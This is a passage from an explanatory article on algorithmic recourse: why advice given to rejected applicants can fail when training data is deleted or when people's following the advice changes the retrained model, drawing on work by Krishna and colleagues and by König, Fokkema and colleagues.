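| Census | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression, robust recourse was about 10% further away on the two larger datasets and 65% further away on German credit, which has only 1,000 people. For neural networks, it was two to four times as far away. A refused applicant would therefore have to do more, and often much more, to guard against deletions that might never happen.

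With logistic regression, almost all of the robust recourse remained valid after Krishna and colleagues removed between 0.5% and 5% of the training data. With neural networks, the robust method clearly did better than its competitors on the bail data, but on the census data it did about as well as an older method that protects against small changes to the model's parameters.

All of these removals were random, although the theorem concerns the worst case. The experiments also set $\delta$ to zero, which leaves no allowance for errors in the influence estimates. With the lender's 14 cases, influence functions estimate that the worst two deletions are the two Bs, which would lower the multiplier from 28 to about 21.9. Robust recourse with $\delta = 0$ would therefore raise the feature to 0.94. But deleting the two As lowers the multiplier to 20, so the applicant would score only 18.7 and the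 lender would refuse. The feature must reach 1.025 to be safe against any two deletions. The errors should be much smaller in a large dataset, but a test against chosen deletions would be more convincing than one against random deletions.

A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if a retrained model makes a different prediction. The lender, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk of retraining.

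### When following the advice changes the model

Recourse can also fail because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for programming jobs. The model favors applicants who are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code, because good programmers often are. The company therefore advises rejected applicants to post there more often, and many of them use tools that post automatically. When the company retrains the model on data that include these applicants, GitHub activity no longer predicts skill. The new model gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice.

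GitHub activity is an effect of being a good programmer, while a degree in software engineering is a cause. König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, recourse advice can invalidate itself only if it tells people to change an effect, such as their GitHub activity, or if an effect influences who gets the advice or what it recommends.

The second problem can arise even if the company recommends only degrees. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants who already have a degree are qualified, so the model accepts people with degrees. It rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, all of whom have low independence, which the model can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up 20% of the training data, about 43% of all people with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified, and the retrained model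 rejects that whole group.

In experiments, König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals with two causal methods. One causal method looks for the easiest action that changes the prediction, and the other looks for the easiest action that makes the person qualified. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so ordinary counterfactuals and the first causal method recommended changing effects. On college data, where the model predicted first-year grades, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed this advice by nearly 80%. The acceptance rate for the second causal method did not change there or in any of the five artificial settings.

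König and colleagues therefore recommend giving only advice that would improve a person's actual qualifications. Institutions often can't do this reliably because they don't know which features cause someone to be qualified. Such advice can also be harder to follow, since earning a degree takes far longer than automating posts on GitHub. It also doesn't protect applicants when training data is deleted, because retraining may result in a higher standard even for people whose qualifications have improved.
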